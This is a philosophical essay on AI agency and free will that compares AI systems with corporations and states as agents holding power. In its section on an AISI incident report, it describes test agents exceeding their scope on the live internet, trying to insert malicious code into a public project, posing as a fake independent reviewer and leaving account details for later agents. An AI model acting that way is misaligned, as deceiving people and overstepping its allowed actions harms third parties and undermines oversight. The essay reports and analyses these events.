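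METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, at around 50 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set.

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a human, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent can do half of all two-hour jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are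 for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and the tasks are cleaner than most real work, with success criteria that a computer can check.

The estimates have become less reliable as the agents' abilities have exceeded what the tasks can measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Moving to the larger set of tasks had raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake then cut recent models' figures by up to 20%.

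Difficulty alone is weak evidence of agency, since a calculator can do in a second what would take a clerk all day. But METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only given what one has already tried. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as one long task. Succeeding at a long task requires keeping track of one's situation and staying directed at a result, so long horizons are some evidence for all three conditions together.

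### The agents that left their test

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, found that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet during its tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how staff were testing seven models on cyber-security challenges set in simulated networks. They had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

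In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, including one that posed as an independent reviewer. A human spotted the problem and refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the attempts caused real-world harm.

AISI explains the agent's conduct by its goal of solving the challenge it had been set. A complete record of the computation would, in principle, account for every message the agent sent, but it would not show what the proposed code, the messages to strangers and the false reviewer had in common, which is that each might have got the agent closer to a solution. We can also infer from the goal that the agent would have had no use for a false reviewer if the maintainer had accepted the code at once.

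The agent also seems to have had a false belief. According to material from AISI's technical paper, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), the agent apparently mistook the project for one connected to the challenge. Since there was no connection, the explanation for its choice of target has to be that it represented the project as connected. Similarly, someone may go to the kitchen for tea because they believe there is some, even though the tin is empty.

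A sceptic can answer that the model had learned from many accounts of break-ins and continued a familiar story. Willison found it entirely unsurprising that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. Both points help explain why something like this was likely, but not how the agent adapted when a particular person raised a particular objection. The sceptic might add that the model was only playing a character with a goal, but this still explains the behaviour by a goal, and the remaining dispute is over whose goal it is.

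The assigned goal doesn't fully explain the behavior, because most agents with the same kind of task stayed within bounds. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. AISI says that such mistakes aren't the whole explanation either, since some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed. Fourie treats the deception as anecdotal evidence of an instrumental goal, which is a goal that nobody assigned but that helps the agent reach an assigned one. Calling the evidence anecdotal is reasonable, since there were ten runs.

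It is less clear that the agent intended to deceive a real person. AISI can't say when, if ever, the agent thought its actions were real rather than part of a fictional test. The agent's written reasoning included a plan to make the false reviewer look independent, but such text may not reflect the process that produced the behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues, whom Timaite and Castelle cite, criticise researchers for assuming that it does.

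Goal-based explanation is therefore indispensable for AI systems in the same limited sense as it was for the long-lived court, and safety researchers badly need to know the pattern it captures.

### Could an AI system have free will?

List argues that if we have good explanatory reasons to treat an AI system as a choice-making agent, we have good reasons to credit it with free will. He takes three conditions to be jointly necessary and sufficient for free will: intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. He offers these as a test and doesn't say whether any current system passes. Martela (2025) applies much the same test and concludes that some agents built on language models already have "functional free will".

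List answers the objection that AI systems are "just" mechanisms, and so not intentional agents, by separating levels of description. A neuroscientist can describe a voter's brain cells while a political scientist describes her preferences, and both can be right.

The condition of alternative possibilities is harder to meet, because the software may be deterministic. List notes that explaining an action by goals presupposes options. When we ask why a self-driving car drove through a junction rather than stopping, we assume that it could have stopped. He also argues that determinism at a low level is compatible with real options at a higher one.

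Suppose an agent is in state M, which covers everything about its goals and information. Two electronic states, m₁ and m₂, could each realise M. Under the system's laws, m₁ leads to action A and m₂ leads to action B. Given m₁, only A is possible, but given M, both A and B are. List holds that the possibilities relevant to choice are those at the level of M, where we explain actions by goals.

List's logic is sound, but it applies to dice too. If we describe a die only as having been shaken, it may land on any face, even if its exact motion determines which. List would reply that these are not options for an agent, since we don't explain how a die lands by its goals. That is fair, but it means that whether a system has options in List's sense depends mostly on whether it is an intentional agent. This will not satisfy someone who thinks that freedom requires a system to be able to act differently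 in exactly the same physical state. If the physical world is deterministic, though, people don't have that kind of freedom either.

Causal control requires an agent's mental states to make the difference to what it does. When List votes in a committee, his intention to vote "yes" makes the difference to his arm going up if the arm would have stayed down without the intention, and would go up again with the same intention in similar circumstances. The exact state of his neurons is too specific to make the difference, because many other neural states would also have raised his arm.

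For an AI system, the question is whether its actions vary more systematically with its goals and representations than with the details of its computation. AISI's tests provide mixed evidence. The goal of solving the challenge explains the general direction of the agents' efforts well, but it doesn't control whether an agent deceives anyone, since agents with that goal usually deceived no one. A more specific intention might have controlled that, but to find out, researchers would have to identify the intention inside the system and vary it.

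List considers a chess computer as a possible counterexample, since it too compares options and picks the best. He denies that it has free will because we could describe it equally well as a rule that takes each position to the next. He concedes in a note that if the rule has to mention the program's objective, we may not have eliminated choice. He also suggests that an AI system could have free will if it were so complex that explaining it without mentioning goals was infeasible in practice. This fits awkwardly with his realism, because what is feasible depends partly on the explainer's skill. More skilled explainers, such as Nozick's Martians, might find no free will in a system where we find it.

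Many AI systems act only when someone prompts them, and the philosopher Sven Nyholm concludes that we should understand their agency as part of a collaboration that humans start and supervise. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for a while but real when active. He also imagines a military drone that patrols a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. On his account, such agency doesn't require consciousness. Free will isn't enough for moral responsibility, which also requires moral agency.

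### Does an agent have to keep itself alive?

Enactivists reject the functionalist starting point. They ground agency in the way living things are organised, and on the formulation that Fourie summarises, they require three things:

- **Individuality.** The system itself produces the boundary between it and everything else, so that an observer doesn't have to draw one.
- **Normativity.** Some outcomes are good or bad for the system because its own existence depends on them.
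- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system actively regulates its exchanges with its surroundings and isn't just pushed about by them.

A bacterium meets all three conditions. It builds and repairs its own membrane, it dies without food, and it swims towards sugar. The AI agent repairing the booking software seems to fail at least the first two. Engineers decide where it begins and ends, and a failed repair harms the company but doesn't affect whether the agent survives. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) concludes that current language models are not agents. Facal reports that at the 2026 symposium, Barandiaran suggested calling them intelligence without agency. He added that they can still change human agency profoundly, because they operate in the language people use to coordinate and decide.

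Enactivism has the advantage of explaining why anything matters to an agent. A functionalist can say what role a goal plays, but has less to say about why failing to reach it should be bad for the system itself. This matters a good deal for whether an AI system has interests, but less for predicting and explaining what it does. A hunger striker, for example, pursues a goal that may kill her, and to explain what she does next we need to know what she is demanding, not how her body maintains itself. An enactivist can answer that only a living creature could have come to hold such a goal. Goals may have first arisen in living creatures, but it doesn't follow that they can't arise in other ways.

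Some of the symposium's speakers treated agency as a matter of degree. Clémence Bergerot, who uses criteria close to Barandiaran's, found that systems that learn from rewards meet them in rudimentary form, though designers set the systems' goals and limits. Sebo distinguished minimal agency, which involves goal-directed and adaptive behaviour, from intentional agency, which adds beliefs and desires, and rational agency, which adds reflection on those beliefs and desires. He advised asking which capacities matter for the question at hand. This advice helps, but it doesn't answer Anandi Hattiangadi's objection at the symposium that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions of any kind. In her view, they reproduce patterns in linguistic data, and agent-like behaviour is not evidence of agency.

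She is right that resembling an agent is not enough to be one, since a recording of a conversation resembles a speaker. The evidence against her view is that AI systems have internal states that track places and dates, and that they adapt their behaviour to new obstacles. Her view would be much stronger if experiments showed that those internal states did not influence what the systems do.

### Agency as something people ascribe

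In a 2025 paper, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is something people ascribe to one another in social life, not a property an individual has. They think both sides are therefore mistaken to look for it inside a model, and that whether something counts as an agent can vary with the observer and the setting.

In linguistic anthropology, Enfield and Kockelman describe agency along two dimensions. Flexibility consists of controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability consists of being open to praise and blame, having a right to act, and having duties. Timaite and Castelle applied this scheme to six definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s. All six included control and design, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any form of accountability.

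Timaite and Castelle argue that companies can benefit if the public believes AI systems act for themselves, because the companies can then blame an opaque neural network for harm caused by their own decisions. They call this "agency washing." To show how little accountability current systems have, they ask whether a user would blame an AI agent, expect it to answer truthfully for its conduct, or give it a gift and expect one in return. They would like regulators to license agency for particular purposes, much as California has granted and withdrawn permission for self-driving cars.

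The worry about blame is serious. Fourie notes that nobody has attributed the unauthorised actions in recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic to any particular agent, whether company or developer. But a claim can be true even if a company would benefit from it, and an agent's existence doesn't excuse whoever set it to work. An employer can be held responsible for what an employee does. AISI, for example, described its agents as pursuing goals and also said that its own choices had helped make the behaviour possible.

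Timaite and Castelle's broader argument has trouble explaining how people can be wrong about what is an agent. If agency were only a matter of ascription, a village that blamed the weather for a bad harvest, and expected it to make amends, would have made the weather an agent. The village seems to be wrong, and the reason has to be something about the weather. Requiring accountability also seems too strict, since it would exclude a hunting cat, which is an agent but can't be held accountable. They have described something important, but it is closer to moral or legal standing than to intentional agency.

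They also criticise experiments on deception in AI, arguing that researchers who tell a model to "want" something that calls for deception have assumed the agency they later claim to find. This was a reasonable complaint about studies that worked that way, but it doesn't apply to AISI's tests, where nobody told the agents to deceive anyone and the evaluators were surprised by how far the agents went.

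### Which thing is the agent?

If AISI's tests involved an agent, we still need to say what it was. List holds that free will belongs to the AI system as a whole and not to the computer running it, just as it belongs to a person and not to her brain. That rules out the hardware but leaves several candidates, and who did what depends on which of them is the agent.

| Candidate | What it is | Two separate runs of Mythos 5 | One run's false identities |
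|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights, which many runs use at once | One agent | The same agent |
| Running instance | The model at work in one run, with that run's text | Two agents | One agent |
| Persona | A character in the text, such as a helpful assistant or a false reviewer | Depends on the characters | Several agents |
| Whole system | Model, scaffold, tools and stored memory | Two agents, unless they share a memory | One agent |

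The model is an awkward candidate for the agent because it may be used in many runs at once. One run may include a maintainer's refusal of some code while another does not, and the weights don't record what either run contains. But the weights shape how a system tends to behave, which may be why Mythos 5 was responsible for so many of the unsanctioned actions.

The false reviewer was more like a ventriloquist's dummy than something with a mind of its own, so not every persona should count as an agent. A persona set up by a developer's instructions is a harder case, because it may organise everything the system does in a run. Even then, the system keeps track of the task, and the persona describes how it does so.

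That leaves the running instance and the whole system, which differ mostly in tools and memory. METR chooses a scaffold for each model it tests and adjusts that scaffold to deal with spurious failures, so strictly speaking a time horizon measures the model and scaffold together, even though the chart gives the model's name. The whole system also fits the three conditions best, because it has all of the beliefs, the goal and the means of acting.

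Agents of this kind are often short-lived. The timeline of the most serious case that Willison reproduces covers 34.5 hours. It can also be unclear where one agent ends and another begins. AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and that later agents found and used them. AISI calls this collaboration between independent agents, but if those agents had shared a full set of notes, it would be nearly as natural to say that one agent had continued through several runs. Lawmakers who gave AI systems duties would have to decide whether to count one agent or several, but the facts about the software may not favour either answer.

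An enactivist would take this as confirmation, since a bacterium's boundaries don't depend on anyone's decision. The unclear boundaries make it hard to count AI agents or follow one over time. They are less of a problem for explaining a single run, in which one system kept a record of what it had tried and used it to choose what to do next.

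## How corporations and AI systems compare as agents

A court that follows its precedents and an AI agent that works around a refusal both seem to act on beliefs and goals, though one consists of people and the other of software. List goes further and proposes that group agents are a special case of AI systems, with social rather than electronic hardware.

The proposal rests on multiple realisability, the idea that different materials can do the same job. Two people can play the same game of chess with wooden pieces, on a screen or by post, because a bishop is whatever moves as bishops do. Functionalists think beliefs and goals are also defined by what they do. List names three kinds of hardware for agency: biological in humans and other animals, electronic in AI systems, and social in groups. He takes the term "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who used it for voting systems and other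 shared procedures that we can study as computations. Parikh was not writing about group agents, but premise-based voting fits his description well, since the court takes in votes and derives a verdict by a fixed rule.

An organisation could run a language model by hand. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. If a million clerks each did one operation every ten seconds without a break, they would take about 23 days to produce a token. This slowness is compatible with multiple realisability, which concerns whether a material can do a job, not how fast it does it.

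The clerks are an unusual organisation because none of them would need to know or care what the text was about. A real company depends on its members' judgment about customers, the law and each other. If the proposal means only that people can serve as the parts of a computer, it is true but describes few organisations. It is more interesting if it means that people who use their own judgment can together form an additional agent, but that agent's parts are very unlike a computer's.

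### From the artificial man to artificial creatures

The comparison between institutions and machines is much older than computers. Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), suggests that a watch, which moves itself by springs and wheels, has a kind of artificial life. He then describes the state as an "artificial man", bigger and stronger than a natural one, which people make for their protection. In his description, sovereignty is its soul, magistrates are its joints, reward and punishment are its nerves, counsellors are its memory, and civil war is its death.

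Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, used the comparison as a warning. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) argues that when a bureau, laboratory, army or corporation uses people as cogs and levers, it matters little that they are flesh and blood. His claim is narrower than List's because it applies to an organisation only so far as it stops its members from acting as responsible people, so it fits the million clerks far better than a good hospital.

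Wiener also distinguished two ways a decision-making machine can go wrong. A machine that cannot learn will follow its instructions completely literally, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants a father's wish for money through compensation for his son's death. One that learns is more like a djinnee in a bottle, and need not decide as we would have. He thought organisations could be dangerous in both ways.

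The computer scientist Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argues that corporations meet the textbook definition of an intelligent agent in AI. He thinks some are more independent than others. A tiny company is hardly distinct from the person who set it up, but Apple was distinct even from its founder Steve Jobs, since it fired him in 1985. Kuipers accepts that one could describe the firing as politics among senior managers, but replies that the politics was also how the company made its decision, much as competition between signals in a brain determines which neuron fires. The firing is good evidence that Apple was not simply Jobs, but weaker evidence that it was more than the managers who defeated him.

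Philosophers soon applied the theory of group agency to AI as well, and List credits Migle Laukyte with the fullest discussion before his own. The political theorist David Runciman gave a talk called *States, corporations, thinking machines* at an AI conference in 2017, and later wrote a book on the comparison, *The Handover* (Runciman, 2023). He presents modern states and corporations as the forerunners of AI, and also as its creators, because their power made it possible to build. They also helped bring about a huge rise in wealth and life expectancy, which he calls the "First Singularity", after the futurists' name for a coming moment when machines transform human life.

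Runciman, however, means something different by an artificial agent. He thinks the state is set apart by the scale on which it acts, and that it is no smarter than the people in it. He says Hobbes never credited the state with an intelligence of its own. This is a little too strong, since Hobbes gave it a memory and called equity and laws its "artificial reason and will". By List's definition, something that acted on a vast scale without representing anything would be powerful but not an agent.

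In *David Runciman's armchair politics*, a hostile review, Eagleton (2023) complains that Runciman's book never properly defines "artificial" and seems to use it to mean "collective". The complaint is a good one. People make languages and marriages as well as companies and computers, so being made by people is no reason to think two things work alike. List's comparison avoids this problem because he first defines "agent" and then argues that both corporations and AI systems qualify.

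### Six differences

Two things can both meet the conditions for agency and still differ a great deal in other ways.

| Property | Group agent | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| What it is made of | People, with their rules, records and equipment | Trained weights, other software and computers |
| Human participation | People must keep making or carrying out its decisions | People build and maintain it, but it can act without them |
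| Speed | Each step takes as long as people need to read, talk and decide | Often several times faster than people at tasks it completes |
| Copying | Others can copy its rules, but not its members | Engineers can copy it exactly |
| Memory | Documents, and members' knowledge and skills | Weights, the text of the current run and saved files |
| Source of moral competence | Members' moral judgment, used through procedures | Rules or training, so far as it has any |

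A company is made up of people, who have their own careers and opinions and can resign. In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that we lack a good mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents. He wants one that treats a company and its employees as the same type of object, so that it can describe conflicts between them. For example, a company might try to make its employees more loyal, or increase its own agency by reducing theirs. An AI system has no such conflicts with its computer chips. But Kulveit suggests that we can think of a trained system as containing smaller AIs, one that aims to be helpful and another that aims to be harmless. These parts may also conflict, though unlike employees they have no lives outside the system.

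List thinks that AI systems may become more autonomous than groups, because they can run with little or no human input. Evolutionary computing, in which programs vary and compete in an artificial environment, might produce systems that nobody designed. People would still have to supply electricity and replace broken machines, but they wouldn't have to make decisions, whereas a company needs people to make its decisions or at least carry them out. Kirkus Reviews (2023) quotes Runciman making the same point about the state, that humans "are the source of its ability to function". Kuipers imagines a financial corporation with no workers or shareholders. He defines a corporate entity as one made up of other intelligent agents, so this corporation would qualify only if the software running it contained agents.

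A large company can do thousands of things at once, but a decision that has to go through five people can't go faster than they do. This delay may give a board or a regulator time to stop a bad plan before the company finishes carrying it out. An AI agent may finish a similar plan before anyone reads its first report.

Comparing AI systems to corporations is most misleading when it comes to copying. Runciman thinks that modern states and corporations, unlike older ones, are replicable, since much the same blueprint has worked in places as different as Denmark and South Korea. Eagleton replies that feudalism also spread across much of the globe, and that we can't understand the British and Bolivian states without the colonialism, conflict and revolution that formed them. Even if Runciman is right, only the blueprint spreads. A bank that opens a branch abroad can send its rulebook, but it has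 to hire new people, who will interpret the rules in their own way. In contrast, every copy of an AI system's weights has the same abilities and flaws as the original.

Companies, like AI systems, can be hard to count. Kuipers points out that companies can split, merge and own one another, and that people can set up dummy companies to hide who is responsible.

He also thinks a company's knowledge is mostly in its members' minds and skills, including their sense of how things are done there, and only partly in databases and reports. A company can therefore lose a great deal of knowledge when a few people retire. But its members learn every day and can notice that a ten-year-old instruction no longer makes sense. Engineers can back up everything an AI system has stored, but the system will learn little that lasts unless someone retrains it or it keeps good notes.

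The most important difference between corporations and AI systems may be the source of their moral competence. Pettit calls an agent "conversable" if others can challenge it with reasons, including moral ones, and get reasons back. Corporations can be conversable, but a referee of List's paper wondered whether this is only because their members are. List answers that it matters whether the corporation as a whole responds to reasons, not how it does so, and that conversability is also multiply realisable, meaning that different underlying mechanisms can produce it. He concedes that if groups can be conversable only by having conversable members, this might be an obstacle to building a conversable AI system, which has no members.

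His answer is fine in principle, but it takes away much of the support that companies could give to the case for AI. An ethics committee works because its members can already recognise cruelty or unfairness. Good committees show that procedures can use human moral judgment, but they are little evidence of whether engineers can produce such judgment in something else. Answering that will require evidence about AI systems themselves.

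### Made of people, or only made by them

Hobbes says that man is both the material and the maker of the artificial man. People make AI systems but are not their material. A sculptor makes a statue out of marble, and the statue can survive the sculptor's death but not the loss of the marble. A company's founders are like the sculptor, and its present members are like the marble. An AI system's engineers are also like the sculptor, but no people correspond to the marble.

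When people change their minds, corporations and AI systems respond differently. If two of three judges come to doubt that there was a contract and vote accordingly, the court's finding changes. But if an engineer comes to regret a goal she trained into a system, the system keeps that goal until someone retrains it. Likewise, an AI agent will carry on with a task that its user privately no longer wants done, because it responds to what she typed.

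This affects how one can argue that each kind of agent is distinct from the people behind it. A group's attitudes supervene on what its members think and do, but the impossibility theorem rules out the simplest way of reducing one to the other. A referee also commented that List has no such theorem for AI, so his claim that an AI system's agency is irreducible to that of humans might be less well supported.

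List concedes that he has no formal result for AI systems and that the cases are "somewhat different", but he denies that this weakens his claim. The argument for group agents needed a theorem because a group's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes, which seemed to threaten the group's independence. An AI system's attitudes don't supervene on anyone's attitudes, so this threat doesn't arise. At most, people's attitudes causally influence the system's, as parents influence the adult their child becomes.

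He is right about this, but it doesn't show that AI systems are agents. The states of a thermostat or a hurricane don't supervene on anyone's attitudes either. If an AI system's attitudes don't supervene on ours, then any agency it has is its own, but it may not have any. The people in a company plainly have beliefs and goals, and the dispute is over whether any of those beliefs and goals belong to the company itself. So it is harder to show that a group is distinct from the people behind it, while it is harder to show that an AI system is an agent at all.

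An AI system's states supervene on its computations, and a sceptic may try to reduce its agency to those. The impossibility theorem can't be used to block this reduction, because circuits don't hold judgments that a procedure could combine. Explaining away an AI system's goals as arithmetic would also leave no agent in the system, whereas fully explaining a company's decisions by its members' decisions would still leave the members as agents.

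### Are corporations already superintelligent?

If corporations are a kind of AI, they may also be the first superintelligent kind. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, examines the argument for this in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*. Corporations can think about the world in general and outperform individual people at many mental tasks. They also have goals, such as profit, that differ from humanity's. They would therefore seem to be superintelligences with the wrong goals, and we have lived with them for a long time.

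Whether corporations are superintelligent depends on what the word means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds and far outperforms any existing system across very general fields. A quality superintelligence is vastly smarter than people even at the same speed. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* concludes that corporations come closest to the collective kind, but Bostrom reserves that term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than today's human groups.

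Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, sorts tasks by whether many people can work on them in parallel. Corporations are superhuman at tasks that divide well. A company with thousands of engineers can design every part of an airliner, which no individual could do. At other tasks, a corporation performs at best like a very able human. If a proof depends on one idea that nobody on the staff is capable of having, hiring more people of the same ability won't help.

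A company can have a hundred people try a problem separately and keep the best attempt. That attempt should be better than the average employee's and may be better than the most talented employee's on a bad day. But the company is still choosing among human attempts, and it has to recognise the best one. Groups often fail to do this; for example, two judges on a court of three can outvote the only one who understands the case.

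This reply is partly true by definition, because extra people can't help much with a problem that doesn't divide. Its force depends on how many important problems are like that, and people have found ways to divide problems that once seemed to need a single genius. A reader's comment on AISafety.info's article goes further and suggests that a clever enough organisation of human-level minds could emulate a greater one. This is possible in principle, because if some program would be superintelligent on a computer, enough clerks could carry out its steps. But at 23 days a token they would be too slow to be useful, and the intelligence would come from the program, not from the clerks' own minds. Existing corporations are nothing like this, so calling them superintelligent is misleading. Runciman's description of the state as having greater power to act, without greater intelligence, fits most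 of them better.

### Which lessons carry over

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, warn of an "analogy trap", in which lawmakers treat AI as one more product, platform or piece of infrastructure. They would class some advanced systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They base this on the systems' position and effects, without claiming that AI is conscious or a person. But this is still an analogy with institutions, so a lesson about corporations should carry over to AI only if the reason it holds for corporations also holds for AI.

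One lesson that passes this test is that an agent may pursue a cruder goal than it has to. Kuipers argues that American law lets a continuing business consider its employees, customers and the environment, provided its directors can justify this by shareholders' long-term interests, although people often say the law obliges companies to maximise shareholder value above everything else. Many companies maximise profit anyway. If the way people measure and reward success can narrow a company's goals like this, it could do the same to an AI system, whatever its official purpose.

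Kuipers also thinks that competition gives companies a drive to survive, because those that fail to protect their wealth disappear. A robot may or may not have such a drive, depending on how it was designed. But AI systems could acquire one without anyone intending it if they faced similar selection, with developers modeling each new version on those that were best at staying in use.

Social pressure works less well on AI systems than on corporations. A company can't feel shame, but its managers can. Kuipers hopes that companies will learn to draw on their members' moral sense instead of overriding it. Criticism of an AI system may also shame its developers into changing it, but they are outside the system, which can keep acting until they do.

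The fact that we have survived corporations is also a poor guide to the risk from AI. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* responds to the researcher Katja Grace's argument that corporations' track record is a reason to doubt the basic case for AI risk. It argues that governments are the most powerful human organisations, so we should look to them for the largest risks. Grace's argument does count against the view that non-human goals and some superhuman abilities are enough for catastrophe. But governments and corporations have both had to work at human speed and through people who might refuse to go along, so we can learn little from their record about agents without those limits.

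In 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, imagined a *machine à gouverner* that would predict how people would behave and find the state's best move. Wiener thought such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He was more afraid that a small group of people would use it to increase their control over everyone else.

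## How non-human agents come to make high-stakes decisions

Wiener feared that a small group could rule through a machine. The group would then hold the power, whether or not the machine was an agent. Being an agent also does not give a machine or a company any power of its own.

*Reckoning with AI Agents*, by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert, summarises a 2025 symposium at Oxford that discussed a scheme by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel. The scheme rates a system's autonomy (how independently it can act) separately from its efficacy (how many effects it can have on the world and how much they matter). It also rates how complex the system's goals are and how wide a range of tasks it can do. To gain efficacy, an entity needs some way to direct people, money or machines.

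### Routes to power

The most direct route is delegation, in which someone who already holds authority has other people treat an entity's outputs as decisions. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, which turned a trading firm into something close to a government. A hospital delegates on a much smaller scale when it tells nurses to see patients in the order a triage program assigns. Whoever delegates a power can usually take it back, but sometimes only after great harm. Britain ended the Company's rule in India in 1858, after a bloody rebellion.

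AI systems can come to make high-stakes decisions without anyone planning it. If an official must write a page of reasons whenever she departs from a computer's risk score, but nothing when she follows it, she will soon follow it most of the time, though the decision is formally still hers. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think AI systems gain much of their authority this way, because people accept the systems' outputs by default as objective and efficient.

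Legal recognition lets a company own buildings, sign contracts and sue, even after all its founders have died. In the United States it has also brought constitutional rights. In 1976 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising drug prices, holding that the First Amendment's protection of speech covers commercial advertising. Coates (2015), in *Corporate Speech & the First Amendment*, finds that corporations have begun to displace individuals as the amendment's direct beneficiaries. The Court heard an average of 4.3 First Amendment cases a year involving individuals before the 1976 ruling and 3.6 afterwards, while cases involving businesses rose. These counts include cases that businesses lost. Still, a company that can challenge a regulation as a breach of its own rights has a kind of power over the state that an unrecognised group lacks. AI systems have no comparable standing, so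 an AI agent that books a flight does so through somebody else's account.

An entity that controls resources can have power over people who never agreed to obey it. If a mining company is the only large employer in a town, the council will take its wishes seriously even if no law requires it to. An entity can control resources without owning them, as company managers do. An AI agent with a payment card decides how to spend money up to the card's limit, though the card's owner can cancel it.

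An entity's power depends on how many cases it decides, as well as on its power over each one. Simon and colleagues report that Google was processing about 480 trillion tokens a month in 2025, up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier. Most of that text probably played no part in important decisions, but the volume suggests how often a fault in one model could recur. Suppose that 1,000 officials each wrongly refuse 2% of claims, all for different reasons. A claimant wrongly refused by one official has a good chance with another. If a single program wrongly refused 2% of all claims, it would make the same number of mistakes, but the same people would be refused wherever they applied.

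Organisations become dependent on a system as they rearrange their work around it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe how staff become skilled at working with the system, other software is built to rely on it, and removing it becomes very disruptive. But this dependence may give power to the system's supplier rather than to the system itself. Participants at the Oxford symposium worried that companies in many sectors rely on the same few technology firms. If a bank cannot operate without a certain model, the firm that sets the model's price has power over the bank. The model itself gains power only if it can use the bank's dependence to pursue its own goals.

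### The rise of corporate actors

Organisations have used all of these routes, and the sociologist James Coleman tried to determine how this had affected everyone else. In *Power and the Structure of Society* (1974) and *The Asymmetric Society* (1982), he distinguished natural persons from "corporate actors", such as governments, businesses, trade unions and associations. Corporate actors get their rights and resources from natural persons, who give them up in the hope of achieving more together.

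Suppose 1,001 people each put $100 into a fund and decide by majority vote how to spend it. Each member gives up full control of $100 for one vote over $100,100. If the others vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, any given member's vote has about a 2.5% chance of breaking a tie. The control each member loses passes to the fund and its procedure, or to whoever decides what the members vote on. It does not pass to the other members, since they are all in the same position.

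The asymmetry in Coleman's title is between individuals and the organisations they deal with. A large employer has many applicants, a legal department and long experience of hiring, while an applicant may have one offer and a week to consider it. To show that such dealings had become more common, Coleman charted who took part in cases before New York's highest court from the mid-nineteenth century to the 1970s. He also used Ronald Burt's figures on who appeared on the front page of the *New York Times* from the 1870s onwards. On both measures, the share of corporate actors rose and that of natural persons fell.

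The legal historian F. W. Maitland, quoted by the legal scholar Peter d'Errico, remarked in 1900 that corporate groups had been increasing much faster than natural persons all over the world. This continued in the United States, where the number of corporations filing tax returns rose from about 350,000 in 1920 to nearly 1.7 million in 1970, while the population did not quite double.

In a talk reported by the University at Buffalo School of Law, the legal scholar Marc Galanter said that the share of federal civil cases in which a natural person sued an artificial one, such as a company, rose from about 40% in 1970 to 60% by the mid-2000s. He had argued in 1974 that parties who often go to court have an advantage over those who go once, because they can keep permanent lawyers and choose which cases to fight.

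These figures are good evidence that people deal with organisations more than they used to, but weaker evidence that organisations have more power over them. A rise in lawsuits against companies might mean companies do more harm, or that the law has made them easier to sue. Galanter thought individuals were increasingly using the law to try to control artificial persons. The count of corporations also includes shell companies, which are legal persons but not agents.

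### Measuring corporate power today

InfluenceMap, a research organisation, runs a database called Carbon Majors that traces emissions to the producers of fossil fuels and cement. Its January 2026 update linked half of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from these sources in 2024 to 32 companies, compared with 36 the year before. Most of those emissions came from customers' cars, boilers and power stations. The companies could not have prevented all of them, because if one had pumped less oil, a rival might have pumped more. But the figure shows how few organisations decide how much fuel to extract. Saudi Aramco, the largest emitter on the list, belongs mainly to the Saudi state, and many of the others are also state-owned, so it isn't obvious whether the companies or their governments hold the power.

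Revenue is a more common measure. Amazon's revenue in 2025 was about US$717 billion, while the Australian federal government took in a little over A$700 billion (less than US$500 billion) in its 2024–25 financial year. In 2018, the campaign group Global Justice Now compared the revenues of governments and corporations worldwide and found that 69 of the 100 largest belonged to corporations.

Campaigners have also compared companies' revenues with countries' GDP, which is a mistake. GDP counts only the value that a country adds, while revenue counts the full price of everything a company sells. A shop that buys a coat for $75 and sells it for $100 has revenue of $100 but adds only $25 of value. In 2000, Sarah Anderson and John Cavanagh ranked countries and companies together this way and found that 51 of the largest 100 were corporations. When the economists Paul De Grauwe and Filip Camerman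 used value added for companies too, the number fell to 37.

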